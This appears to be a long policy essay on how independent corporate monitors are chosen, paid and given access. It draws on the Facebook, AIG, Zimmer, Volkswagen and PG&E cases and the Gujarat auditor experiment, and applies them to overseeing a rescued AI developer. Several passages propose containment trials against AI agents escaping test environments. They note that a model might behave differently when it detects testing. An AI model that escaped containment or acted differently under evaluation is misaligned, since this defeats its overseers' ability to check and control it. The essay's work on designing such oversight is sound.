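The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment, which covered the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021) reported in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, for the news service MLex, that Protiviti used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards body, as its benchmark. Protiviti stated in its summary that it had not relied primarily on assertions by Facebook's management.

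Protiviti found that the programme's scope and structure were "logical and appropriately comprehensive" and that its main foundations were in place. It also found gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work". In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) listed three priorities:

- The company's privacy organisation had to become a more independent compliance function.
- Staff across the company had to document risks and controls more rigorously.
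- Facebook had to make more use of automated tools to protect privacy.

The company's public account was gentler. Michel Protti (2021), its chief privacy officer for products, called these "opportunities for improvement" in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* and described them as normal for such a new and complex programme.

Protiviti also tested whether outside apps could do only what Facebook's terms and technical documents allowed. This was much closer to the test that might have exposed Kogan's app. Outsiders cannot judge how good the test was, because the FTC released the report with the testing method blacked out, along with the number of documents Protiviti had read and people it had interviewed (Swift, 2021, *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*). The company, by then renamed Meta, said the redactions protected confidential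 commercial information and were standard practice.

In May 2023 the FTC relied on the assessment when it issued an order to show cause, which requires a company to explain why the agency should not change an existing order. The FTC alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme. It said its staff had found that the most serious deficiencies and the "sheer number" of gaps presented "substantial risks to the public", as quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023). The FTC also wrote that the gaps were "of varying significance", according to the law firm ZwillGen. Because of the redactions, the public cannot tell whether Protiviti rated the gaps as severely as the FTC's staff did.

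Meta rejected the allegation. *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (Meta, 2023) pointed out that the assessment covered only the first six months of a twenty-year order and said Meta had complied with every requirement. In its formal response, Meta (2024) argued that the FTC had confused gaps in the programme with ineffectiveness, contrary to compliance principles that other federal agencies recognise. In a companion filing, Meta (2024) said that it had addressed all of the 2021 findings and that the next assessment, in 2023, had affirmed the programme's original design.

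The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Reply to Legal Issues* (2024) answered that general compliance principles did not excuse Meta from having an effective programme by the order's deadline. Both sides have a point. A thorough assessor will find weaknesses in almost any new programme, and punishing a company for each one would encourage it to hide them. But the company should not be able to excuse every serious weakness as an early difficulty. The order set a deadline and required the assessor to report gaps, but it did not say how many gaps, or how serious, would amount to a breach.

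Another of the FTC's allegations was easier to test. The agency said coding errors in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, had let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Meta disputed that this broke any order and said it had disclosed the errors itself. But an outsider could check for such errors by trying to add an unapproved contact to a group.

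### AIG's consultant and the limits of his remit

An assessor can test thoroughly and still miss the largest danger if the order does not cover it. When the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion credit line in September 2008, the company already had an independent consultant, James Cole, a lawyer in private practice who later became deputy attorney general. The government had required AIG to hire a consultant under earlier settlements.

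Those settlements were about accounting. In 2004 AIG settled accusations by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department that it had helped PNC, a bank, make PNC's accounts look better than they were. The consultant had to review similar past transactions and the procedures of a new AIG committee that would vet future ones. A 2006 settlement over AIG's own accounts widened the consultant's remit to include AIG's controls over financial reporting and its compliance and legal functions.

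AIG's 2008 crisis came largely from its securities lending programme and from credit default swaps, in which one of its units had promised to cover losses on mortgage-linked securities. The settlements did not require Cole to judge whether AIG had taken on too much of this risk or had enough cash to meet its counterparties' demands.

In February 2008 AIG disclosed that its auditor had found a material weakness in how it valued the swaps. Valuation is part of financial reporting, so Cole's remit arguably included the controls for valuing the swaps, but not the decision to sell so many of them. His reports were confidential, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the public had no right to see them as court records. So it would be unfair to conclude that he overlooked something he had a duty to find.

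A government rescuing an AI developer could easily make the same mistake, especially if it based an order on an old complaint about privacy or advertising. Even a safety order might cover only the models a company releases to customers. An order with that limit would have left out the experimental models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Rewriting "maintain a reasonable safety programme"

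A vague duty may also be unenforceable. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down an FTC data security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, as too vague, according to PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes*. The order had required the company to make its security reasonable without explaining what that meant. The FTC made its later data security orders more specific. Gray noted a related problem with the Facebook order, under which the FTC would have had to prove that the privacy programme was unreasonable, although experts had no agreed standard for judging that.

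Suppose the government wants to prevent AI agents from escaping a test environment. It could replace "maintain a reasonable safety programme" with a condition like this:

> Except during the trials described here, the company may not let a covered model use software tools or a network until the assessor has run 300 containment trials on it. This applies to both internal and customer use. The assessor must choose the trials at random from a larger pool that the company has not seen. The model passes only if it reaches no system outside the test environment in any trial. The assessor must repeat the trials every 90 days while the model is in use. If the model fails, the company must cut off its access to tools and networks within 24 hours and notify the agency within three days. It may restore access only after the model passes 300 new trials.

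The model passes if it reaches an outside system in none of 300 trials. The assessor picks the trials, so the company cannot design its own test. Testing, cutting off access and telling the agency each have a separate deadline. The order would also need to define "covered model", and the definition should include experimental models.

The numbers are only illustrative. A model that escaped in 1% of trials on average would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, while one that escaped in 0.1% of trials would have about a 74% chance. The test would therefore catch frequent failures much more reliably than rare ones. To have a 95% chance of catching the rarer problem, the assessor would have to run about 3,000 trials, which would cost more and could delay a release.

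These figures also hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested, so the assessor should also examine a random sample of records from the model's everyday work, much as a reviewer at Facebook would have needed to follow the data that real apps collected.

A specific condition also covers only one danger. For example, a developer could pass every containment trial and still neglect security against theft. The government could write similar conditions for the other main risks and keep the general duty as a backstop, although that duty would probably be harder to enforce.

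With a threshold of zero, the developer could not argue, as Meta did, that a failure was just a gap in a young programme. It might still dispute whether an event was an escape, for example if a model had guessed a password but not used it. The order should define "escape" with such examples and give the assessor a fixed number of days to decide borderline cases.

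## Choosing a monitor who stays independent

Even a precise condition leaves important decisions to the assessor. In the containment example, the assessor picks the 300 trials and decides whether a borderline event was an escape. A developer with influence over the assessor could get easier trials and more lenient rulings without breaking the order. The same risk applies to a monitor with a wider remit.

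### Four routes to capture

A company can influence its monitor in four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others:

- **Pay.** The company pays the monitor, so a monitor who upsets it may face arguments over invoices and budgets.
- **Choice.** The company helps to choose the monitor and can look for someone with a reputation for leniency. Nobody has to discuss the future reports.
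- **Later work.** The monitor may hope for another contract, either from this company or from others in the industry that have noticed how the monitor treats clients.
- **Information.** The monitor learns much of what happens inside the company from its managers, who decide what to volunteer and how to explain a bad result.

Facebook chose PwC, paid it and supplied much of its evidence. Because all three applied at once, PwC's favourable reports cannot show which of these affected its findings, or whether any did.

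Taking the choice away from the company creates a different risk, because officials may appoint their friends.

### John Ashcroft's appointment at Zimmer

In September 2007 the leading makers of hip and knee replacements agreed to pay $311 million and hire monitors to settle claims that they had paid surgeons to use and promote their products. Christopher Christie, the US attorney for New Jersey, picked five firms as monitors, according to Courthouse News' *Ashcroft's Law Firm Scores A Big One*. He chose the firm of John Ashcroft, the former attorney general, to monitor Zimmer Holdings of Indiana. Christie had worked under Ashcroft until Ashcroft resigned in 2005.

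Ashcroft's monitoring contract was worth between $28 million and $52 million, for what the University of Virginia described as 18 months of work. At a hearing in March 2008, Linda Sánchez, the subcommittee's chair, complained that Christie had given no public notice and invited no bids. She also cited press accounts that Ashcroft had needed considerable time to learn about the business he was to monitor. Her remarks are in the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Deferred Prosecution* (2009).

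UPI (2008) reported that Ashcroft denied receiving special treatment and told the hearing that his work "did not cost taxpayers one thin dime". A Republican member quoted a New York Times report that outside lawyers did not consider the fees excessive. But neither point explains why Christie chose Ashcroft over other candidates. Favouritism may even be easier when the company pays, because the official is not spending public money and avoids the usual bidding.

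Sánchez also pointed out that a company facing prosecution has little choice but to accept the monitor a prosecutor wants. A developer that needs a rescue within days would be in much the same position.

### The Justice Department's 2008 rules

The Justice Department sent Congress its first guidance on monitors less than 24 hours before the hearing. Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, set out nine principles. Craig Morford was then the acting deputy attorney general, and lawyers still call the document the Morford memo. Its main rules on selection are:

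- A US attorney may not choose or veto a monitor alone. A committee that includes an ethics adviser and at least two senior or experienced prosecutors must consider the candidates.
- The Office of the Deputy Attorney General must approve the choice.
- Where practicable, the parties should consider at least three qualified candidates.
- The government should turn down anyone whose ties to the company would make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality.
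- The company should promise not to employ the monitor, even through a subcontract, for at least a year after the work ends.

These rules would have made the Zimmer appointment harder, because Christie would have needed approval from Washington, but they do not require public notice or bidding. The impartiality test covers the candidate's ties to the company, while the memo relies on general federal conflict-of-interest rules for ties to prosecutors. The committee's members also normally work in the office that negotiated the settlement.

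The one-year ban leaves a gap too. A firm can wait a year, or it can work for the company's competitors immediately.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that prosecutors had followed the memo but had not fully documented how they chose monitors. Without such records, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a monitor was chosen on merit or as a favour. In August 2009, the department introduced procedures for documenting the selection.

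The memo applies only to deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. The Department of Justice has separate principles for monitors in civil settlements, which are closer to what a rescued developer might sign. Both are guidance for the department's own lawyers, and an order drafted by the FTC or the Treasury would need its own rules.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

None of this shows whether choosing and paying monitors differently makes them more honest. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment on environmental audits, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

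Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an auditor who filed false reports could lose it, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings.

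The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool and nothing from the plant. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
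3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent readings in both groups.

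Under the old rules, auditors had invented much of what they reported. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

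Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

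Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The way plants were penalised probably explains this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. Accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected a serious penalty.

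The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks would let auditors take the extra money without reporting more accurately, and re-checks without random assignment would still give them a reason to seem lenient.

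### From factory readings to an AI developer

A factory's emissions reading is far easier to check than a company's safety programme. The limit is a number, and a second technician can sample the same chimney ten days later. But when two reviewers disagree about a safety programme, that does not prove that either was biased.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while a rescue order would cover one developer whose models few organisations could test. A monitor would need months to learn how such a company works, so frequent reassignment would be expensive. Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may be better when an auditor has to learn about a complicated client. They also warn that over more than two years the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors, which is a serious worry for a twenty-year order.

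The findings carry over best to conditions with a definite result. Suppose a second team reads the logs from 60 of the 300 containment trials, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. If the assessor had concealed escapes in ten trials, the second team would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If it had concealed escapes in three trials, the chance would be about 49%. Both estimates assume the logs are complete. Reading all 300 would be safer and might not cost much more.

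The experiment offers weaker evidence for monitoring that involves broader judgements, such as whether managers listen to safety staff. The government could still stop the company from choosing and paying the monitor, but it would lose the re-check, which may have been essential to the result.

### How close a monitor should be to the company

A monitor with no financial ties can still learn very little if people are unwilling to talk. Logs record what a model did, but they may not show that an engineer had doubts about a test or that a manager ignored those doubts.

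In *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (Root, 2014), published under her earlier name, the law professor Veronica Root Martinez argued for a closer relationship between corporate monitors and the companies they oversee, because monitors often do much more than check compliance with a list. They find out what went wrong, why, and how the company can prevent it from happening again, and then recommend changes suited to its business. She sees part of this as legal counselling, which serves the company as well as the government.

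Root argued that this counselling would work better under binding rules on confidentiality. She proposed a statute to protect communications among the monitor, the company and the government, much as the law protects what clients tell their lawyers. Employees might then speak more frankly, because they would worry less about their words being used in a lawsuit.

She also warned that a monitor with this protection might become less independent and shield misconduct, and that the public would learn less about the company. A warmer relationship could also lead the company to capture the monitor.

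The Justice Department's 2008 memo puts more distance between the monitor and the company. The monitor is not the company's lawyer, and the company may not seek legal advice from the monitor. Washington Lawyer (2019) likewise describes staying independent as one of a monitor's most important tasks, since the relationship with the company can be long and close.

How much trust the monitor needs depends on the job. An assessor running containment trials needs access to the model but not the developer's goodwill, while someone trying to understand why a model escaped needs engineers to speak openly. Root distinguished corporate monitors from the older kind that courts appoint to check whether the parties are obeying an order. Those court-appointed monitors must keep the same distance from the parties as the court does. An assessor who applies fixed tests is closer to that older role.

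The government could therefore divide the work. One organisation would run the tests and report to the government, while a separate adviser would help the developer fix its problems and could promise employees more confidentiality. That promise should not cover test results or safety incidents. Morford already listed a risk to public health or safety as a reason for a monitor to report misconduct directly to the government rather than to the company.

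An auditor in Gujarat who lied could lose a certificate, but American monitors face no comparable threat. In other work, Root found that lawyers work outside formal professional standards when they serve as monitors, and that nothing constrains monitors who are not lawyers. Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, called for clearer standards and for selecting monitors based on expertise. She suggested that effective monitoring may need teams with combined knowledge of the law, the industry, risk management and company culture.

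Expertise can conflict with independence, however. Many of the people who understand advanced AI models best have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope to work for one. A strict ban on past ties could leave only candidates who need as long to learn the business as Ashcroft reportedly did. It would be more practical to require candidates to disclose their ties, sell any shares and stay out of the industry for a few years after serving as monitor.

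### Meta's auditor and the choice by both sides

At the 2008 hearing, Sánchez described a "hodge-podge" of selection methods. Sometimes prosecutors chose the monitor, sometimes the company did, and sometimes they chose one together with regulators. In at least three cases, a court played a significant part.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division has since settled on having the company propose candidates. Under its May 2025 policy, the company's lawyers recommend three to five people, and a standing committee and senior officials must approve the choice, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). The policy also introduced meetings of the company, the monitor and prosecutors at least twice a year, and caps on the monitor's hourly rates. How much say a company should have in choosing its monitor is still disputed, and it became an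 issue in Boeing's 2024 plea agreement.

Meta's settlement with 29 state attorneys general uses a different method. The states accused Meta of harming children and teenagers through Facebook and Instagram, which the company denied. A federal judge approved the settlement on 26 August 2026, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). Meta must change its products for young users and pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met.

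Meta and a committee of the participating states jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor evaluates whether Meta has made the changes, publishes summaries of its reports and reviews Meta's plans for correcting serious gaps. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion to settle* that Meta hires the auditor, who gets "expansive access to information and resources" and a "right to communicate concerns" to the states. Mondaq (2026) describes this right as a direct line to the attorneys general.

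Joint selection has advantages over the way Zimmer's monitor was chosen. A single official cannot easily reward a friend when several states have to agree, and Meta cannot appoint a lenient auditor alone. Outsiders can also compare the public summaries with later events. But either side can hold out, and Hunton's account mentions no procedure for breaking a deadlock. The two sides may also settle on a cautious candidate whom nobody strongly opposes. An order for a rescued developer could avoid a long vacancy by letting a court choose if the parties have not agreed within, say, 60 days.

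### Comparing the selection methods

The table compares the main methods. The signs in the last column are reasons to investigate but do not prove capture, because each could have an innocent explanation.

| Method | Example | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves | Possible sign of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses, government can refuse | Facebook's assessor under the 2012 order | Favouritism by officials, mostly | Company can pick the most lenient acceptable candidate | Favourable reports while serious incidents come to light elsewhere |
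| Company proposes several, government picks | Volkswagen's monitor; Criminal Division policy since 2025 | Company cannot insist on one person | Every name on the list may be lenient | The same few firms appear on many companies' lists |
| Government lists three, company picks | An option in the 2008 memo | Company cannot fill the list with friends | Company picks the mildest; officials can list their own friends | Companies repeatedly pick the same name and avoid stricter ones |
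| One official picks | Zimmer, 2007 | Company's influence over the choice | Favouritism by the official | Past ties to the official and no record of other candidates |
| Company and several governments agree | Meta, 2026 | Control by one side or one official | Holding out, and a preference for inoffensive candidates | A long vacancy, or findings that soften between draft and final report |
| Court appoints | Court monitors in school desegregation cases | Control by either side | Judge may lack technical knowledge and rely on the parties' suggestions | The monitor keeps adopting one side's account without testing it |
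| Random draw from an approved list | Gujarat | Anyone's choice of a particular monitor | Influence over who gets onto the list | Re-checks find problems that the monitor did not report |

A court is the most obviously neutral party to choose a monitor, but it may not know the field. In a Cleveland school desegregation case that Root mentions, the court appointed a lawyer with no experience in the subject, and experts had to assist him.

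Choosing the monitor by random draw has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from testing the draw as part of the Gujarat package. A draw works well only if the list is long enough. If only three organisations qualify, a developer could cultivate all of them in advance, and the organisations would know that one of them would probably get the job. The government could lengthen the list by including university groups and foreign testing bodies, and by hiring teams drawn from several organisations.

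For a rescued developer, a sensible approach would be for the government to draw up a list of candidates from published criteria and pick the monitor from it at random. The developer could object only over a specific conflict of interest. Whatever the fees, the developer would pay into a fund that the government controls. A different organisation would re-check the test results. Not every monitorship needs all of this. D. Gordon Smith, reviewing a later article by Root, noted her warning against one-size-fits-all rules, and a small company with a narrow duty could manage with a simpler arrangement.

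Replacing the monitor regularly would help over twenty years, but Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors shows that replacement alone is not enough. When every plant can hire a lenient auditor, a new auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the old one. A limit of perhaps five years could work if the developer had no part in choosing the successor, and it would give each monitor time to learn the business.

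None of these methods stops the developer from controlling what the monitor sees. The government can watch for this by recording how it first learns of each serious incident. If it keeps hearing from employees or journalists before the monitor, either the developer is hiding incidents from the monitor or the monitor is hiding them from the government.

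## Giving access and judging compliance: Volkswagen and Pacific Gas and Electric

An independent monitor still depends on the company for documents and interviews, and must then decide what counts as compliance. Volkswagen and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian gas and electricity utility, both had long monitorships. Volkswagen's monitor certified that the carmaker had met its obligations, but the judge supervising PG&E declared that five years of oversight had failed. PG&E went bankrupt during those years, and the state's utility regulator required a new safety monitor as a condition of its recovery.

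### Larry Thompson's two jobs at Volkswagen

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries had equipped about 590,000 American diesel vehicles with software that detected official emissions tests and disabled some of the pollution controls during ordinary driving. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. It also accepted three years' probation and a monitor for at least three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*. A separate civil settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), added a $1.45 billion penalty and required an independent auditor.

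Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, served as both monitor and auditor. The government announced his selection in April 2017, according to NAFUSA's *Larry Thompson Appointed Independent Compliance Monitor of VW* (2017), and he started in June. As monitor under the plea agreement, he assessed whether Volkswagen had a sound programme for preventing and detecting fraud and environmental offences. As auditor under the federal decree and a similar one with California, he checked whether the company had carried out specific duties. For example, Volkswagen had 180 days to separate the staff who tested vehicles for regulators from the staff who developed them.

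The federal decree required Volkswagen to propose three candidates for auditor, and the government could reject them all and ask for more. Each candidate had to agree not to work for Volkswagen for at least two years afterwards, twice the minimum in the Justice Department's 2008 memo.

Thompson needed a large team. His deputy for emissions and environmental matters was Benjamin Wilson, chairman of the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The firm assigned more than 20 lawyers and staff to the work over three years, according to its *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete*. Other members of the team specialised in corporate fraud and compliance.

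The decree let the auditor inspect documents, databases and testing sites, watch procedures in operation, interview anyone from employees to directors, and test the compliance system himself. Volkswagen had to supply whatever he asked for or might reasonably need. If he believed the company was obstructing him, he had to tell the Justice Department promptly.

Each annual audit followed a set procedure:

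1. Thompson sent a draft to Volkswagen and the Justice Department at the same time.
2. Volkswagen had 30 days to comment, and Thompson decided whether to change anything.
3. Volkswagen published the final report in English and German within 21 days, without confidential business information.
4. If the report found a breach, Volkswagen had 60 days to submit a plan for fixing it or explain why it would not.

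Sending the draft to Volkswagen and the government at the same time is a simple way to protect against capture. Volkswagen could still argue for softer wording, but the government had already seen the original.

### The documents Volkswagen withheld

The decree was less clear about documents that Volkswagen considered legally protected. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, and the work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. If Volkswagen wanted to withhold something on these grounds, it had to work with Thompson to settle the matter to his satisfaction, "consistent with applicable law". The clause set no deadline and named no one to resolve disagreements between them.

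In his first audit, published in August 2018, Thompson objected to Volkswagen's use of attorney-client privilege to redact documents, according to the Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal*. DW's *VW auditor* (2018) reported that Volkswagen had also cited privacy rights. Thompson disputed only some of these claims, and the company promised to provide information more readily, according to Euronews' *Volkswagen's compliance monitor urges greater transparency* (2018).

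Volkswagen had a legitimate reason to be careful. It faced lawsuits in several countries, and a company that shares a privileged document with a monitor may lose the right to withhold it from the people suing it. But companies often ask lawyers to investigate a scandal, so they may be able to withhold the documents that best explain what went wrong from a monitor.

An AI developer would probably do the same after a serious incident. If outside lawyers interviewed the engineers about how a model had escaped, the developer could claim privilege over the interview notes. It would have a much weaker claim over the model's logs, because existing records do not become privileged when a company sends them to a lawyer. An order could list the records that the developer must always hand over, such as logs, test results and the original incident reports, and leave privilege to be disputed only for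 other material.

### The audits and the 90-day extension

Thompson's first audit found that Volkswagen had only just begun to take the steps needed to prevent another scandal, according to NAFUSA's *Thompson Report VW Has Work to Do* (2018). He published a second audit in September 2019 and completed the third in June 2020. Volkswagen announced that the third had found no new violations and that the company had met its obligations under the decrees. The word "new" implies that the earlier audits had found some. The final report also included the first two audits' findings, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Dieselgate Concludes in the U.S*, so readers could see the earlier problems as well as the favourable conclusion.

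The plea agreement, by contrast, kept Thompson's reports as monitor confidential. He submitted three, in March 2018, February 2019 and November 2019.

In October 2019 Volkswagen announced that the Justice Department and Thompson had granted it another 90 days, which moved the end of the monitorship from June to September 2020. The company said it needed the time to test its new measures fully and adjust them where necessary, so that Thompson could certify them.

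The extension could mean that Thompson was strict and refused to certify an unfinished programme, or just that a very large company needed three more months. The monitor's reports would probably show which, but the public cannot read them.

### What Thompson certified in September 2020

On 14 September 2020 Thompson announced that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement. According to Beveridge & Diamond, his team had judged whether the company's compliance and ethics programmes were designed and run well enough to give it a reasonable chance of preventing or detecting fraud and environmental offences. Certification goes further than attestation, because the monitor judges the programme itself and not just management's description of it. But it does not establish that nobody at Volkswagen was breaking the law, that every car met its emissions limits or that the programme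 would keep working after the monitor left.

Volkswagen reported nearly 300 new or revised internal rules, a larger whistleblower system and a single code of conduct for all its brands. Thompson called the company "a better organization today than it was three years ago" but warned that it would need "continued vigilance".

Volkswagen planned to introduce its new integrity and compliance system at about 850 subsidiaries by 2025, but only 639 had started by the end of 2020, according to its *Holistic integrity and compliance management system*. About a quarter had not begun three months after the certification. This was not necessarily a breach, since the plan may have gone beyond the plea agreement. Still, someone who read only the announcement could easily think the system was already in place everywhere.

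The certification also left out Porsche AG and its North American business, which the monitorship never covered, although they belonged to the group and had sold some of the vehicles with the illegal software. Thompson's final audit covered Volkswagen AG, Audi and two American subsidiaries, according to Auto-Medienportal's *Volkswagen kam seinen Verpflichtungen nach*. The civil decree did give Porsche its own duties, including emissions tests. An order for an AI developer should name every affiliate that trains or runs its models, or the developer could move risky work to an unnamed affiliate that the monitor cannot inspect.

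### Testing the cars as well as the programme

The civil decree included a more direct check on whether Volkswagen had stopped cheating. For model years 2017 to 2019, the company had to test its cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. Each year it had to cover a third of its test groups (sets of similar vehicles that regulators certify together), and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could choose which ones. An outside firm had to test cars from two more groups a year, using its own methods.

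The decree's testing rules dealt well with the original fraud. Volkswagen's software had worked by recognising laboratory tests, so the decree required tests on public roads and at a range of temperatures. The tester chose each car at random from normal production and recorded the test method beforehand. Volkswagen had to publish the results and could not claim that they or the methods were confidential. By contrast, the FTC blacked out the testing method in Protiviti's assessment of Facebook.

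With one car from each group, however, the outside firm had to test only six Volkswagen cars in three years. The decree also acknowledged that US law had no standard for using these road tests to decide whether a vehicle complied. A bad result would have prompted questions, but would not by itself have proved a violation.

An AI developer's order could combine the two approaches, provided that a favourable opinion on the safety programme did not cancel a failed test.

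A third party also audited Volkswagen's environmental management for three years and produced separate reports on Volkswagen AG, Audi and the American business, according to Automotive World. In September 2019 the company accepted a second auditor in an agreement with the EPA to avoid exclusion from US public contracts. That auditor was due to stay until August 2022, almost two years after Thompson's certification. A developer that sells to the government might accept continued oversight for the same reason, even after repaying a rescue loan.

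### PG&E's monitor and the gas pipelines

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people. A federal jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, five related to its gas safety duties and one for obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 the court put PG&E on probation for five years and ordered it to hire a monitor. The company and prosecutors together chose the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, and Mark Filip led the work.

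The monitor started with 15 technical requirements for gas safety, PG&E's ethics programme and its general efforts to become safer. Some were easy to measure. PG&E had to test the strength of at least 500 miles of pipeline in 2017 and 2018, and it tested 540. It also had to adapt 300 miles so that inspection devices could travel inside, and it adapted 397. Filip's team attended several of the strength tests and checked the mileage, according to his closing report, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021).

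The report called the progress in gas safety sustained and substantial. No customer had been killed or injured in a gas pipeline explosion since San Bruno. But PG&E had begun some of the reforms before the monitor arrived, and such explosions are rare, so the monitor may not deserve all the credit.

### The wildfires and the bankruptcy

The greater danger came from PG&E's power lines. In dry, windy weather, a tree that falls on a live line can start a wildfire. PG&E's equipment was involved in deadly fires across northern California in 2017, and in 2018 the Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire.

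The monitor's original remit did not include wildfires, much as the consultant's remit at AIG did not include most of the risks that ruined the company. Unlike AIG's settlements, PG&E's probation gave a judge continuing control. Judge William Alsup extended the monitor's work to wildfire prevention in late 2018 and early 2019, and added conditions in April 2019 and August 2020. A court needs some way to extend an order that lasts for years to dangers that nobody foresaw, even if the extension comes late.

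PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims from the fires. It settled them for more than $25.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *PG&E’s Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022). Its probation continued throughout the bankruptcy, so a monitor was checking its trees and power lines while it restructured its debts.

Filip soon found that PG&E was meeting targets in ways that did little for safety. When the company was short of its tree inspection target in 2019, it departed from its own risk model and counted stretches of line with few or no trees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020). To Filip, this suggested that PG&E had put the target ahead of reducing the most important risks.

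In his closing report, Filip raised a similar doubt about "system hardening" (replacing or protecting lines that might start a fire). PG&E had included lines it was rebuilding after fires in its totals. Filip wrote that without them, the company would have missed its annual targets in both 2019 and 2020.

A developer could treat safety tests the same way. If an order required 1,000 tests a year, the easiest way to comply would be to run most of them on models unlikely to fail. The assessor should therefore choose which models to test and give priority to the most dangerous ones.

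PG&E's managers also kept leaving. In about four and a half years, the company had five chief executives, six heads of gas operations, four heads of electricity operations and at least 45 board members. A new executive may not understand or support a predecessor's promises, and a twenty-year order would probably outlast several sets of managers.

### The judge's closing verdict

Alsup assessed the probation six days before it ended, in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). He wrote that during its five years PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. (KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* reports 111 deaths.) The goal had been to rehabilitate the company, and he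 had to "acknowledge failure".

He blamed two long-standing problems. PG&E relied on outside contractors to find dangerous trees, and then blamed them when they missed one. It also wanted to keep the power on, even when doing so was dangerous.

The company's power cuts illustrate the second problem. After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed making PG&E cut power before windstorms to lines threatened by trees. PG&E strongly opposed this, so he urged the company to do it rather than ordering it. PG&E later did so voluntarily, and in the severe windstorms of 2019 none of its distribution lines, the smaller lines that serve customers, started a fire. But customers complained, and PG&E relaxed its rules on power cuts. In 2020 a tree fell on a line that was still live and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

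Alsup's account suggests that a judge or monitor should turn an important safety measure into a binding condition once it has been shown to work. Otherwise the company can weaken it when it becomes expensive or unpopular. That does not mean Alsup should have ordered the power cuts from the start, since they can harm people who depend on electricity and he had less evidence then.

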